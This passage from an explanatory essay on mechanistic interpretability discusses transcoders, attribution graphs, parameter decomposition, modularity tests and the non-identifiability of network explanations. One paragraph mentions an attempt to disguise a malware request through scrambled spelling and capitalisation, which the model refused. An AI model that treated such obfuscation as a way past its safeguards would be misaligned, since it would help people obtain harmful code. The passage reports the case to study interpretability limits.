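where a₁ lists the activations of the features that read from layer 1, and the matrix D₁₃ holds their contributions to layer 3. The loss adds up the squared errors of all the layers and a sparsity penalty. If the predictions replace every MLP while the attention layers stay as they were, the result is a substitute for the whole model.

To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues fix the substitute's attention patterns at the values they had in the original and add an error term to each prediction to make up the difference from the original layer's output. The corrected substitute then gives exactly the same output as the original, but only for that input, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out. This match is no evidence that the features are right, because the error terms make up the difference however wrong the features are.

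An attribution graph is a diagram of how the corrected substitute processes one prompt. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active features, the error terms and the possible outputs. The strength of an arrow from one feature to another is the first feature's activation multiplied by a weight. Because the attention patterns are fixed, the strengths of the arrows into a feature add up to its total input. If a "Texas" feature contributes 1.0 to a "say Austin" feature, a "say a capital" feature contributes 1.5 and an error term contributes 0.4, the total input is 2.9. The 0.4 remains unexplained because no arrows lead into error terms.

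Full graphs are too large to read, so Ameisen and colleagues remove the least influential nodes. The pruned graph is typically a tenth of the size and explains 20% less of the behaviour. They then group similar features by hand.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024. The model completed the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas excite features for Texas. Together with features for saying a capital, these excite features for saying "Austin". A direct arrow also runs from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to use a memorised shortcut alongside the two-step route. The simplified graph resembles a box-and-arrow model in psychology, except that each box stands for a specific set of numbers.

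### How closely the substitute matches the original

Without the error terms, the best substitute for an 18-layer research model chose the same next token as the original for 50% of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues excluded the easiest cases by testing only prompts that the original completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence. Agreement of 50% is far better than chance, because a model chooses among thousands of possible tokens.

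Lindsey and colleagues report that their attribution graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful ones captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. One reason is that the method takes attention patterns as given. When Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered "B" to a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)". It didn't show how the model identified 1945 as the correct year, because that step depended on where the model attended.

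Results from 2026 vary with the model and the test. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports that a substitute for a 0.6-billion-parameter model chose the same next token as the original 98.7% of the time. The prompts were chosen for a study of how models use stored information, and any with an obvious next token would raise the figure, so it doesn't show that substitutes have become twice as accurate. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey from November, still lists incompleteness and scalability among the open problems of research into networks' internal mechanisms.

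*CLT-Forge* (2026) reports on open cross-layer transcoders for two small language models, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. In the transcoders' graphs, about 80% of the influence on the output traced back to the input tokens rather than error terms. The figure was 61% for one of the example graphs that Ameisen and colleagues published. In image models, *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) found that performance stayed close to the original model's when transcoders replaced only the late layers, but fell when they replaced all layers.

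These scores apply to whole substitutes or whole graphs, but readers usually see a much simpler diagram. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately did not measure how much of the behaviour their simplified diagrams explain, because the diagrams omit necessary but uninteresting steps. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that, for an earlier method of building graphs from features, the small circuits that researchers interpreted had a faithfulness of 0.21. A score of 1 would mean that a circuit fully reproduces the behaviour when everything outside it is set to its average.

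The most important new result is that many transcoder features are nearly copies of single neurons. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) found this in a study of 13 publicly available transcoders. These copies made up about half of the active features in the models' late layers.

Shabalin and Piotrowski also built a substitute from the neurons alone, keeping only the most active ones at each position and training a simple correction to the layer's output. This substitute rebuilt the activations less accurately than transcoders, but its next-token predictions were closer to the original model's. Some of what transcoders learn therefore seems to improve the reconstruction without affecting the model's behaviour.

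Another test compared how each layer's output and its transcoder's output respond to small changes in the input. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, a typical transcoder scored about 0.3. The features that resembled neurons also scored about 0.3 on their own, while the remaining features scored about 0.05.

This evidence weakens the case against neurons as units, at least in late layers. A neuron's strongest activations were about as easy to interpret as a transcoder feature's, although its weaker ones mixed unrelated topics. However, for about three-quarters of 1,500 two-word phrases, a transcoder had a feature that responded to the phrase, while almost no phrase had its own neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the original model represents such phrases separately.

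### Parts, reifications and fictions

A direction in a network's activations is a joint state of real neurons, like the joint level of the two units that carried one number in the earlier example. It therefore meets Godfrey-Smith's condition that functional components be parts or states of parts, but so does every other direction, including those that make no difference to the network. A transcoder's features are further removed from the network's own parts because they belong to the second model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that an attribution graph explains the substitute first, and explains the original network only if the substitute is faithful to it.

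Some features look like fissional reifications, the kind of mismatch in Buckner's classification that splits one thing into several. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completed with the word "during", and looked for a "say 'during'" feature that was active on all of them. They found none, because each feature covered only some of the prompts. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* shows how this can happen with a property that varies continuously around a circle, as the time of day does. A sparse autoencoder with four features divides the circle into four arcs, and one with 24 features divides the same circle more finely.

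Cross-layer features can also merge steps that are separate in the original network. For a prompt that pairs Zagreb with Croatia and asks for the partner of Copenhagen, a substitute with a separate transcoder for each layer contains a long chain of features for Copenhagen, which the cross-layer version collapses into features at the first layer. This makes the graph easier to read, but it hides any steps in which features for Copenhagen and Denmark strengthen each other. If the original network takes those steps, the merged feature is a fusional reification.

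The connections that let a feature write to many later layers are the nearest thing to JIM's fast enabling links. In the original, each MLP computes its own output from its input, but in the substitute a feature at layer 1 can supply part of layer 10's output without any computation at layer 10. Ameisen and colleagues knew that this gave the substitute a different causal structure, and accepted it because it made the graphs simpler. Preliminary results from Shabalin and Piotrowski also suggest a difference from the original, since features that relied more on these connections resembled neurons less.

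Error terms mark where the account is incomplete, as a black box does in a mechanism sketch, and nobody mistakes them for an explanation.

One way to tell whether a mismatch matters is to change the input. Suppose that part of a network multiplies two signals, *a* and *b*, which are each 0 or 1, and that in all the training text they are either both present or both absent. A substitute that merely copies *a* will fit the training text perfectly:

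| Input (a, b) | Original: a × b | Substitute: a | Error term needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The mistake shows up on the third input. An error term of −1 would restore the match for that input, but the explanation would still omit *b*. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge more generally that even a transcoder with no error on its training data might have learned a different function from the original's.

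In one reported case, someone disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling and capital letters, and Claude 3.5 Haiku refused it. Almost all the nodes for the scrambled text were error terms, so the graph could not show what had led to the refusal. The substitute model failed on the kind of unusual input for which an explanation would have been most useful.

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) argue that such problems come from the form of the substitute. A transcoder adds up simple functions that differ in kind from those the network computes, so it is hard to relate its features to the network's weights or to predict how the network will handle a new kind of text. The paper proposes dividing the network's weights into parameter components instead.

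Sparse autoencoders have a similar weakness. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) concludes that training them to reconstruct activations does not guarantee how their features will behave outside the training data. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) reports failures on new combinations of features, even when the training data included each feature separately, and examines whether the learned directions or the encoder is at fault. If only the encoder is at fault, the features could be real even though the autoencoder detects them poorly.

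*Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) found that one type of sparse autoencoder reconstructed unfamiliar images well, so the failures are not universal. However, good reconstruction alone does not show that the features have the right effects.

### Changing features in the original

Defenders of these methods have a strong reply: changing a feature in the original model often has the effect that the graph predicts. In the example with signals *a* and *b*, removing *b* from an input of (1, 1) would change the original model's output, which a graph without *b* could not have predicted. Interventions can therefore expose a faulty substitute without any new text.

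Lindsey and colleagues chose their labels and groups of features before measuring the effects of interventions. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. They then suppressed the Texas features and activated California features found using a prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento".

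A second case concerns rhyme. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break. Lindsey and colleagues activated features for "rabbit" or "green" at the same point in 25 other poems, and the next line ended with the chosen word in 70% of cases. However, they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined.

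Some of the predictions are weak tests of the graph. Suppose a graph implies that feature A excites B, B excites C, and C makes a word more likely. When researchers suppress A with attention fixed, the effect on B follows almost automatically, because they calculated the arrow from A to B from the same weights. Ameisen and colleagues say that they get this result "for free". A stronger test is whether C and the final word also change. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* argues in the method's favour that the answer "Sacramento" came from the original model, and that a substitute that misrepresented the computation would tend to predict effects that did not appear in the original.

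Larger tests give mixed results. Over 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature (1 would mean that both measures ranked every pair in the same order). When Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in the original model and the corrected substitute, the effects were similar one layer later but diverged increasingly over further layers.

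The way researchers intervened on features also somewhat favoured the method. They usually changed whole groups of features and chose the layer where the change had the largest effect. They often had to push features well below zero instead of switching them off, which suggests that the features captured only part of what the model was using.

Predictions are also more accurate about the direction of an effect than about its details. When the model added 36 and 59, suppressing the features for a final 6 changed its answer from 95 to 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last place. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for a final 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91.

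The group of Texas features is still a good functional component by Weiskopf's test, because changing it alters the answer in a large, specific and repeatable way. That does not make it a single thing in the network, since Lindsey and colleagues assembled the group by hand and one of its features responds mainly to law and government in Texas. The claim is also limited to prompts like those they tested, because of the errors on unusual inputs.

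The case that features are real parts of a network is strongest where they match individual neurons. Earlier researchers had traced addition in the language model Llama-3.1-8B to 28 neurons in one layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski found matching features in three transcoders, and removing their contributions reduced the model's accuracy at addition from 94.3% to 30.6%. A mechanist could accept these features as components without relying on the transcoders, because each corresponds to a neuron in the original model.

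## Finding functional parts in a network's own weights and activity

Researchers can look for components in the original network instead of relying on a second model. One approach is to divide up the network's weights. Another is to check whether different functions use different directions in its activations.

### Dividing up the weights

*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) motivates the first approach by reasoning that if training encodes mechanisms in a network's weights, the weights are a natural place to look for them. The weights form one long list of numbers. Parameter decomposition expresses that list as the sum of several lists of the same length, called parameter components. Any combination of components gives weights for a network with the same layers and activation rules as the original.

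Whole components would take up too much computer memory, so Bushnaq and colleagues work with smaller pieces called subcomponents. Each belongs to one weight matrix, a table of weights that turns one list of activations into another. A subcomponent reads its input along one direction and writes the result along one direction. Suppose a matrix turns the activations (x₁, x₂) into (2x₁ + 2x₂, x₁ − x₂). One subcomponent can read the sum of the inputs and write twice that sum to the first output, while another reads the difference and writes it to the second output:

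| Input | First subcomponent | Second subcomponent | Whole matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | (8, 0) | (0, 2) | (8, 2) |
| (2, 2) | (8, 0) | (0, 0) | (8, 0) |

The network needs both subcomponents for the first input. For the second input, removing the second subcomponent would change nothing.

Countless sets of vectors add up to the same weights, so the sum alone says little about how a network works. Bushnaq and colleagues train their components to meet four requirements:

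1. They add up to the network's weights. A leftover term makes up any difference, and training keeps it small.
2. The network needs as few of them as possible on any one input.
3. Removing the unneeded ones, wholly or partly and in any combination, hardly changes the output.
4. Each one is as simple as possible.

A subcomponent that reads and writes along single directions is fairly simple, but it could still do two unrelated jobs on different inputs. The training therefore gives a larger penalty to one subcomponent that the network needs half the time than to two that it needs a quarter of the time each. Bushnaq and colleagues say they have no principled measure of simplicity and may not have chosen the best penalty.

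### Testing components by removing them

A separate network, trained at the same time, estimates how important each subcomponent is at each position in a text, from 0 (unneeded) to 1 (essential). The method then multiplies each subcomponent by

m = g + (1 − g) × r

where g is the subcomponent's importance and r is a number between 0 and 1. An essential subcomponent always has a multiplier of 1. An unneeded one can have any multiplier from 0 to 1, so the method may remove it, keep it or weaken it. Training rewards decompositions for which the output stays nearly the same whatever the values of r.

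Removing all the unneeded subcomponents at once would be a much weaker test. Suppose that subcomponent A raises the score of a word by 5 and subcomponent B lowers it by 5. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, but removing only A lowers it by 5. So both are important, even though removing them together would not show it.

The stricter test also rules out a decomposition that memorises the training texts. Such a decomposition could have a separate component for each text that reproduces the network's output on that text alone, plus one more to make the sum correct. It would meet the first two requirements without describing anything the network does. It fails the stricter test because leaving some of the components for other texts switched on would usually spoil the output.

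An earlier version of parameter decomposition chose the values of r at random, which can hide serious errors. Suppose 100 subcomponents judged unneeded do affect a score, half of them adding 0.1 and half subtracting 0.1. With random multipliers, the effects mostly cancel, and the total is usually between −0.6 and 0.6. But keeping all the positive ones and removing all the negative ones changes the score by 5. The adversarial version searches for such combinations and trains the decomposition to withstand them.

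Requiring a decomposition to withstand every combination would be too strict. A network may contain many mechanisms that it isn't using on a given input, each of which adds a little noise. An unrestricted search could select all the noise that pushes in one direction, as in the example, and make harmless mechanisms look important. When Bushnaq and colleagues evaluate a decomposition, they make the search use the same values of r for a whole batch of texts, which favours flaws that recur across texts over accidents of a single text. They say they don't know exactly how much resistance to require.

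### Taking apart a small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They divided 24 weight matrices into subcomponents, leaving out the matrices that convert tokens to activations and back. Of these subcomponents, 9,972 were in use, and the model needed an average of 205 of them at each position.

They measured how well different versions of the model predicted text. A lower error means that the model gives the correct token a higher probability:

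| Version of the model | Prediction error |
|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 |
| All subcomponents, without the leftover term | 2.72 |
| Unneeded subcomponents weakened at random | 2.84 |
| Only subcomponents with an importance above zero | 2.94 |

The rise in error from 2.71 to 2.94 means the probability assigned to the correct token typically falls by about a fifth. The original model had reached an error of 2.94 after about 12% of its training. The decomposition therefore captures much of the model's behaviour but loses a good deal of what the model learned later.

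The adversarial search did more damage. After 20 steps, the altered model's predictions diverged from the original's by 0.83, where 0 means identical predictions. After 320 steps, the divergence was 40.2. Some combinations of supposedly unneeded subcomponents therefore matter a great deal, and Bushnaq and colleagues think a better decomposition could withstand a longer search.

With each method's usual training, parameter decomposition predicted text better than transcoders that used the same number of active parts. This advantage disappeared when Bushnaq and colleagues trained the transcoders, like the parameter components, to match the model's final output. But the new transcoders worked well only under the conditions they were trained in. When every layer received the original model's activations, one set raised the prediction error by as little as 0.18. When each layer instead received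 the output of the transcoders before it, sets trained this way raised the error by about 2.9 to 3.5. Parameter decomposition raised it by 0.32 to 0.42 in either case. The transcoders seem to have learned to suit particular inputs instead of learning what each layer does.

Parameter decomposition also tended not to split one mechanism into many narrow components. When Bushnaq and colleagues increased the number of available subcomponents eightfold, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 (counted differently from the figure above). Transcoders used nearly all the extra features they were given.

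The subcomponents often did not match the model's architecture. Several attention heads in the second layer attend to recent tokens, and Bushnaq and colleagues traced this behaviour to a pair of subcomponents that each span the heads. Removing one of the pair sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in all of these heads, while removing any other subcomponent of the same matrix made no noticeable difference. A researcher who treated each head as a separate part would have found several heads with similar behaviour, whereas the decomposition identifies a single mechanism.

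### Six subcomponents or 150

Given the words "The princess lost", the model predicts "her" with a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues looked for the subcomponents responsible and found two very different answers, depending on how they tested the rest:

| Subcomponents kept at full strength | Others removed | Others weakened at random | Others chosen adversarially |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | Below 0.0005 |
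| 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

The smaller set is easy to understand. Four of its six subcomponents carry the information that a princess is female from "princess" to the next position. The other two respond to the verb "lost" and make a pronoun more likely. The same six are also enough to produce "her" when the prompt is about a lady instead of a princess.

But the six leave out whatever suppresses competing predictions. One sign is that they predict "her" more confidently than the whole model does. The other is that the prediction collapses when the adversarial search leaves a harmful selection of the remaining subcomponents switched on. In Craver's terms, the six are a mechanism sketch with real components. They are enough to determine what would happen if all the other subcomponents were removed, but not if only some were.

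The larger set is also incomplete, since the adversarial search still lowers its prediction to 0.443. Bushnaq and colleagues have not explained all 150 subcomponents either. Their diagrams show how strongly one subcomponent influences another on a particular prompt, but to calculate the output, one would also need to know how the influences combine when they pass through the activation rules.

### Editing and larger models

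If a subcomponent is a real part of a mechanism, changing its output should have a predictable effect. Bushnaq and colleagues changed the output of one that responds to the start of an emoticon, and the model then tended to finish emoticons with "o", as in the surprised face ":o". Ordinary additional training on 947 examples produced the same change with fewer side effects. They say they chose an unusually easy case, in which a few of the model's subcomponents seemed to be used only for emoticons.

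A later experiment is more convincing. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) decomposed only the parts of a 12-layer model that it needed for two lines of code. The model completes "import numpy as" with "np" and "import pandas as" with "pd". They found 248 subcomponents, some of which mattered for only one of the lines. When they swapped the output directions of two pairs of subcomponents, the model completed each line with the other's abbreviation, and its predictions on most other text hardly changed. Training had not prepared the subcomponents for swapping, but Vigouroux and Sharkey tried only these two pairs.

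They also repeated the decomposition using only the two lines of code. The new subcomponents reproduced the model's output on those lines, but removing them disrupted its predictions on unrelated text. A decomposition can therefore reproduce the behaviour it is meant to explain and still divide the network into the wrong parts.

Redundant mechanisms are a harder problem. If a network has two mechanisms that do the same job, a method that looks for as few components as possible may find one and miss the other. It might likewise miss the left kidney in Cummins's example. Vigouroux and Sharkey say that nobody has settled how serious this problem is for parameter decomposition.

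It is also unclear whether the adversarial method works on much larger models. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, applied it to a single matrix in Gemma-2-2B, a model with about two billion parameters. They showed a language model four pieces of text that activated a subcomponent and one that did not, and asked it to find the odd one out. Its accuracy was 0.20, no better than guessing. Its accuracy was 0.62 on components found by their own method, which ties each component to a feature of the activations.

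That method omits the training terms that make components add up to the original weights and withstand independent removal. The higher score shows that its components are easier to recognise, but not that they meet this stricter standard. Still, a component that readers can't understand is of little use in an explanation, even if it divides the weights faithfully.

### Three kinds of modularity

Parameter decomposition produces components first and leaves researchers to work out what each one does. The search for modules in activations begins with two functions that researchers have already named. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, look for a double dissociation, a standard test in neuroscience. Damage to one part must impair the first function and spare the second, and damage to another part must do the reverse. They distinguish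 three ways in which a network can pass:

- **By unit:** each function has its own set of units.
- **By rotation:** the functions share units, but rotating the axes of the activation space gives each function its own axes. Rotated axes stay at right angles.
- **By linear transformation:** the functions have their own axes after a reversible transformation that can also stretch and slant the axes, within limits.

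A network that is modular by unit is also modular by rotation, and one that is modular by rotation is also modular by linear transformation.

Two units that share two functions, like those that passed on two numbers in the earlier example, show the difference. Suppose that one function depends on how much activity lies along the direction (1, 1), and another on how much lies along (1, −1). If the amounts are 5 and 2, the units' activations are 5 × (1, 1) + 2 × (1, −1) = (7, 3):

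| What is ablated | Activations | Amount along (1, 1) | Amount along (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (7, 3) | 5 | 2 |
| First unit | (0, 3) | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| Second unit | (7, 0) | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Direction (1, 1) | (2, −2) | 0 | 2 |
| Direction (1, −1) | (5, 5) | 5 | 0 |

Silencing either unit disturbs both functions, but removing one direction disturbs only one function. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives each function its own axis, even though the network is not modular by unit.

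A rotation could not separate the functions if they lay along (1, 0) and (1, 1), because these directions are not at right angles. The linear transformation that turns (h₁, h₂) into (h₁ − h₂, h₂) would separate them, because it sends the first direction to (1, 0) and the second to (0, 1).

### Ablating directions in recurrent networks

Saha and colleagues tested these ideas on 256-unit recurrent networks, which feed their activations back into themselves at each moment. For each pair of functions, they trained a transformation that divided the activations into three groups of axes, one for each function and one for the remainder. They then ran the network with one group set to zero throughout.

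In one experiment, the networks received noisy evidence about both motion and colour, and a cue told them which to report. The averages for ten networks, using linear transformations, were:

| Axes set to zero | Accuracy on motion | Accuracy on colour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 87% |
| Motion | 51% | 84% |
| Colour | 85% | 56% |
| Remainder | 72% | 72% |

Saha and colleagues score a double dissociation by taking the smaller of the two intended falls in accuracy and subtracting the larger of the two unintended ones. Here the score is 31 percentage points minus 3, or 0.28. Since guessing would give 50% accuracy, the highest score one could expect is about 0.37.

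In the other experiment, each network learned 11 tasks. Saha and colleagues focused on two that need different computations: responding in the opposite direction to a stimulus, and reporting which of two stimuli is stronger. They compared networks with different activation functions. Softplus, a smooth version of the function that replaces negative numbers with zero, tends to produce specialised units, while tanh, which levels off at −1 and 1, does not.

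| Functions and activation rule | By unit | By rotation | By linear transformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two of 11 tasks, softplus | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Two of 11 tasks, tanh | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| Motion and colour, tanh | About 0 | About 0 | 0.28 |

If researchers silenced only units, the tanh networks would not look modular. Every rotation is also a linear transformation, so the small drop from 0.73 to 0.70 must come from an imperfect search or from variation between trials. Because the search may be imperfect, a low score does not prove that no suitable transformation exists.

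Saha and colleagues also separated content from style in image models and grammar from meaning in language models. For the image model Swin-Base, they used photographs redrawn in the styles of different paintings. An image's nearest neighbours along the style axes shared its style 16 times as often as its nearest neighbours along the content axes did. The ratio was 7 when they allowed only rotations and about 1 when they could only sort units into groups. ResNet models were an exception, with weak results for style under every kind of transformation.

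These results are weaker evidence of functional parts, because Saha and colleagues did not ablate anything in the image and language models. They showed that information about style lies along certain directions, but they did not show that the models use those directions. In their own recurrent networks, a direction could carry information that the network barely relied on. A single direction predicted the strength of the motion evidence well, and another did so for colour, but removing either one changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

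### Location and the choice of axes

If researchers can choose the axes, a function can be localised under one choice and spread out under another. In the two-unit example, the first function lies on both axes before the rotation and on one axis after it. A claim that a function is localised is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the axes.

Different operations in a network favour different axes, so the choice of axes is not arbitrary. The next layer's weights can read the direction (1, 1) as easily as they can read a single unit, and parameter subcomponents read along such directions. But activation rules act on each unit separately. For example, the activations (2, −2) lie entirely along (1, −1). Replacing negative numbers with zero gives (2, 0), which is an equal mixture of (1, 1) and (1, −1), so this step mixes two functions that were previously separate.

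Which axes matter also depends on the question. Saha and colleagues point out that when each function has its own units, other circuits need few connections to use it, and damage in one place can spare unrelated functions. Individual units matter when studying a stroke, because a stroke kills cells. But an engineer editing an artificial network can change any direction, so a function with its own direction is effectively localised for that purpose, even if every unit takes part in it.

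This notion of location is liberal, since every direction meets Godfrey-Smith's condition for a functional component. It still has content, because a double dissociation requires a fixed set of directions that makes a specific difference to one function across many trials. Such directions would also pass Weiskopf's test.

### Finding modules or creating them

A linear transformation of 256 activations has 65,536 adjustable numbers. A search over that many numbers might produce a double dissociation even in a network that has no modules, so Saha and colleagues ran several controls to check for this.

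They first looked at what the freedom could achieve on its own. For each of the ten motion-and-colour networks, they tried 100 random transformations that stretched the activations by the same amounts as the trained one but in different directions. They also trained new transformations after shuffling the correct answers for motion and colour:

| Transformation | Average score |
|---|---|
| Trained on the correct answers | 0.261 |
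| Trained on shuffled answers | 0.010 |
| Random, with the same amounts of stretching | 0.0009 |

Shuffling the labels for content and style in Swin-Base had a similar effect, reducing the separation to about the level of chance.

Next, they chose functions that should not separate. Among the 11 tasks, comparing two stimuli overlaps with comparing them after a delay and with comparing them while ignoring other stimuli. For these pairs, the score was about 0.05, compared with 0.70 and 0.47 for the unrelated tasks. All three scores were the best over the settings they tried for linear transformations, so the comparison is fair.

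They ran a similar experiment on images of handwritten digits in 100 styles, and content and style separated as before. They then tried to separate an image's content from the digit it showed, which should be impossible because the exact content determines the digit. The supposed digit axes were slightly worse than the content axes at finding images of the same digit.

The controls with random transformations and shuffled answers are good evidence that the method depends on something in the network and does not create modules out of nothing. It is less clear that the network's computation is divided where the transformation divides it. Setting the remainder to zero lowered accuracy on both motion and colour by about 15 points, so neither function is confined to its own axes. Saha and colleagues also removed each group of axes completely. Searching for harmful partial ablations would be a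 harder test of their modules, since the six subcomponents for "her" passed when the others were completely removed but failed when the others stayed partly on.

A double dissociation also cannot identify a part that both functions depend on. The two comparison tasks may fail to separate because they share a mechanism for comparing stimuli, which could itself be a module. An adder in the Atari chip would also fail the test if every game used it. Parameter decomposition can find shared parts because it does not assign components to functions in advance. Of the 150 subcomponents used to predict "her" in the sentence about the princess, 95 also appeared at the same positions when the model predicted "his" for a prince.

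## Whether a neural network has one correct decomposition

Researchers can divide the same network into neurons, features learned by a second model, parameter components or rotated directions, and some evidence supports each division. If only one is correct, researchers need a test that rejects the others, but if several are correct, a method has not failed just because another method finds different parts. Very small networks are a good place to start because researchers can check nearly every possible explanation of them.

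### Matching an algorithm to a network

An algorithm can give the same outputs as a network without describing how the network works, just as Cummins's two multiplying machines get the same answers by different methods. Researchers therefore also compare what happens when they intervene on the intermediate steps. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if matching interventions on the two give matching results.

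The usual test is an interchange intervention. A researcher runs the network on one input, the source, and records the activations that are supposed to carry the result of one step of the algorithm. The researcher then runs the network on another input, the base, but replaces those activations with the recorded ones. If the same replacement in the algorithm gives the same output, the network and the algorithm match for that pair of inputs.

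Take XOR ("exclusive or"), which outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs, A and B, is 1. One algorithm for XOR has two intermediate steps. P is 1 if A or B (or both) is 1, and Q is 1 unless both are 1. The algorithm outputs 1 if P and Q are both 1. Now suppose that a network has three units and outputs 1 if their activations add up to 5 or more:

| Input (A, B) | P | Q | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total | Output |
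|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| (0, 1) or (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

Suppose the hypothesis is that unit 1 carries P and unit 3 carries Q. Let the base be (0, 0) and the source (0, 1). In the algorithm, P changes from 0 to 1 and Q stays at 1, so the output changes from 0 to 1. In the network, unit 1 changes from 0 to 2 and the others stay at 0 and 3. The total rises to 5, so the network's output also changes to 1.

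The four possible inputs give 16 pairs of base and source. A step's score is the share of pairs for which the outputs match. In this network, Q scores 16 out of 16 in unit 3. P scores 16 out of 16 in unit 1, but also in unit 2. For the pair just described, changing unit 2 instead of unit 1 gives 0 + 2 + 3 = 5, the same total as before. The test was meant to show where the network computes P, but it supports two answers, unit 1 and unit 2.

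### Thousands of explanations for a small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for this problem in trained networks. A method has "identifiability", a term they borrow from statistics, if only one explanation meets its standards of validity. Their main example was a network with two hidden layers of three units each that had learned to compute XOR perfectly. They searched for explanations in two ways.

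In one search, Méloux and colleagues first looked for where a network could compute XOR. They ran every possible subnetwork with all other units and connections removed, and found 85 that did so without error. They then looked for ways to interpret each of these subnetworks by assigning every unit a logic gate, such as "and" or "or", that fitted its activations. They found about 536 interpretations per subnetwork on average, or 45,543 in all.

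The other search started with two XOR algorithms and looked for units whose activations could represent each algorithm's steps with a perfect interchange score. Both algorithms fitted the network, in a total of 159 ways.

Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible if they have the same aim and simplify the network in the same way, but give conflicting accounts of the algorithm or its location. By this definition, most of the 45,702 explanations are incompatible with one another.

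When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of ways to fit an algorithm rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one fit, and none had exactly one interpretation. Training a network to compute several functions at once reduced these numbers, but adding functions beyond about four did not reduce them further. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working subnetworks.

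These counts exaggerate how much the explanations disagree, because some explanations differ only in notation. Méloux and colleagues tested 56 formulas on another XOR network, and four fitted. One formula has the steps "A or B" and "not both", while another has "neither" and "both". They assign these steps to the same units, so they differ only in which activations count as 1 and which as 0. The other two formulas are related in the same way, and each adds a final step that cannot change the answer. Most of the remaining disagreement is about location. Two units fit "A or B" equally well, as in the three-unit example.

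The search that began with location also used a weaker test, which considered only activations that occur when the subnetwork runs normally. One subnetwork had 24 interpretations, and four of these differed only in the gate at the output. Two units feed that gate, and on normal inputs exactly one of them is 1. The four gates therefore give the same answers unless someone intervenes:

| Output gate is 1 if | Normal: 0 and 1 | Normal: 1 and 0 | Forced: 0 and 0 | Forced: 1 and 1 |
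|---|---|---|---|---|
| The second unit is 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| The first unit is 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The second is 1 and the first is 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The second is 1 or the first is 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Forcing the two units into the states in the last two columns would rule out at least three of the four gates. Many of the 45,543 interpretations might fail this kind of test. The 159 fits are better evidence that networks have several valid explanations, because they passed the interchange test.

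### Features that split and combine

Sparse autoencoders, which learn to rebuild a network's activations from a few features at a time, raise a similar problem. The features an autoencoder learns form its dictionary, and the researcher chooses the dictionary's size. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether larger dictionaries approach a "canonical" set of features, one that is unique and complete and whose members cannot be divided further.

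Earlier researchers had found that features split as dictionaries grow. For example, a small dictionary had one feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as text. A larger dictionary had three base64 features, one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded ordinary text.

Leask and colleagues trained eight dictionaries on the language model GPT-2, with between 768 and 98,304 features, and moved features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. Adding a feature should reduce the reconstruction error if it captures something the smaller dictionary lacks, and increase the error if it repeats something already there. They found both kinds of feature. For example, a dictionary of 1,536 features had one for the phrase "make sure", but the dictionary of 768 had nothing similar. When that feature was active, the smaller dictionary's error rose by 0.59 and the larger one's by 0.29.

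Small dictionaries are therefore incomplete, but large ones tend to combine properties that could be separate. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. Six features are enough to describe any coloured shape, with two active at a time. A larger dictionary can have nine features, one for each combination (such as "blue square"), with only one active at a time.

Training favours the nine combined features even if the network represents colour and shape separately, because one combined feature incurs a lower sparsity penalty than two separate features that reconstruct the same activations.

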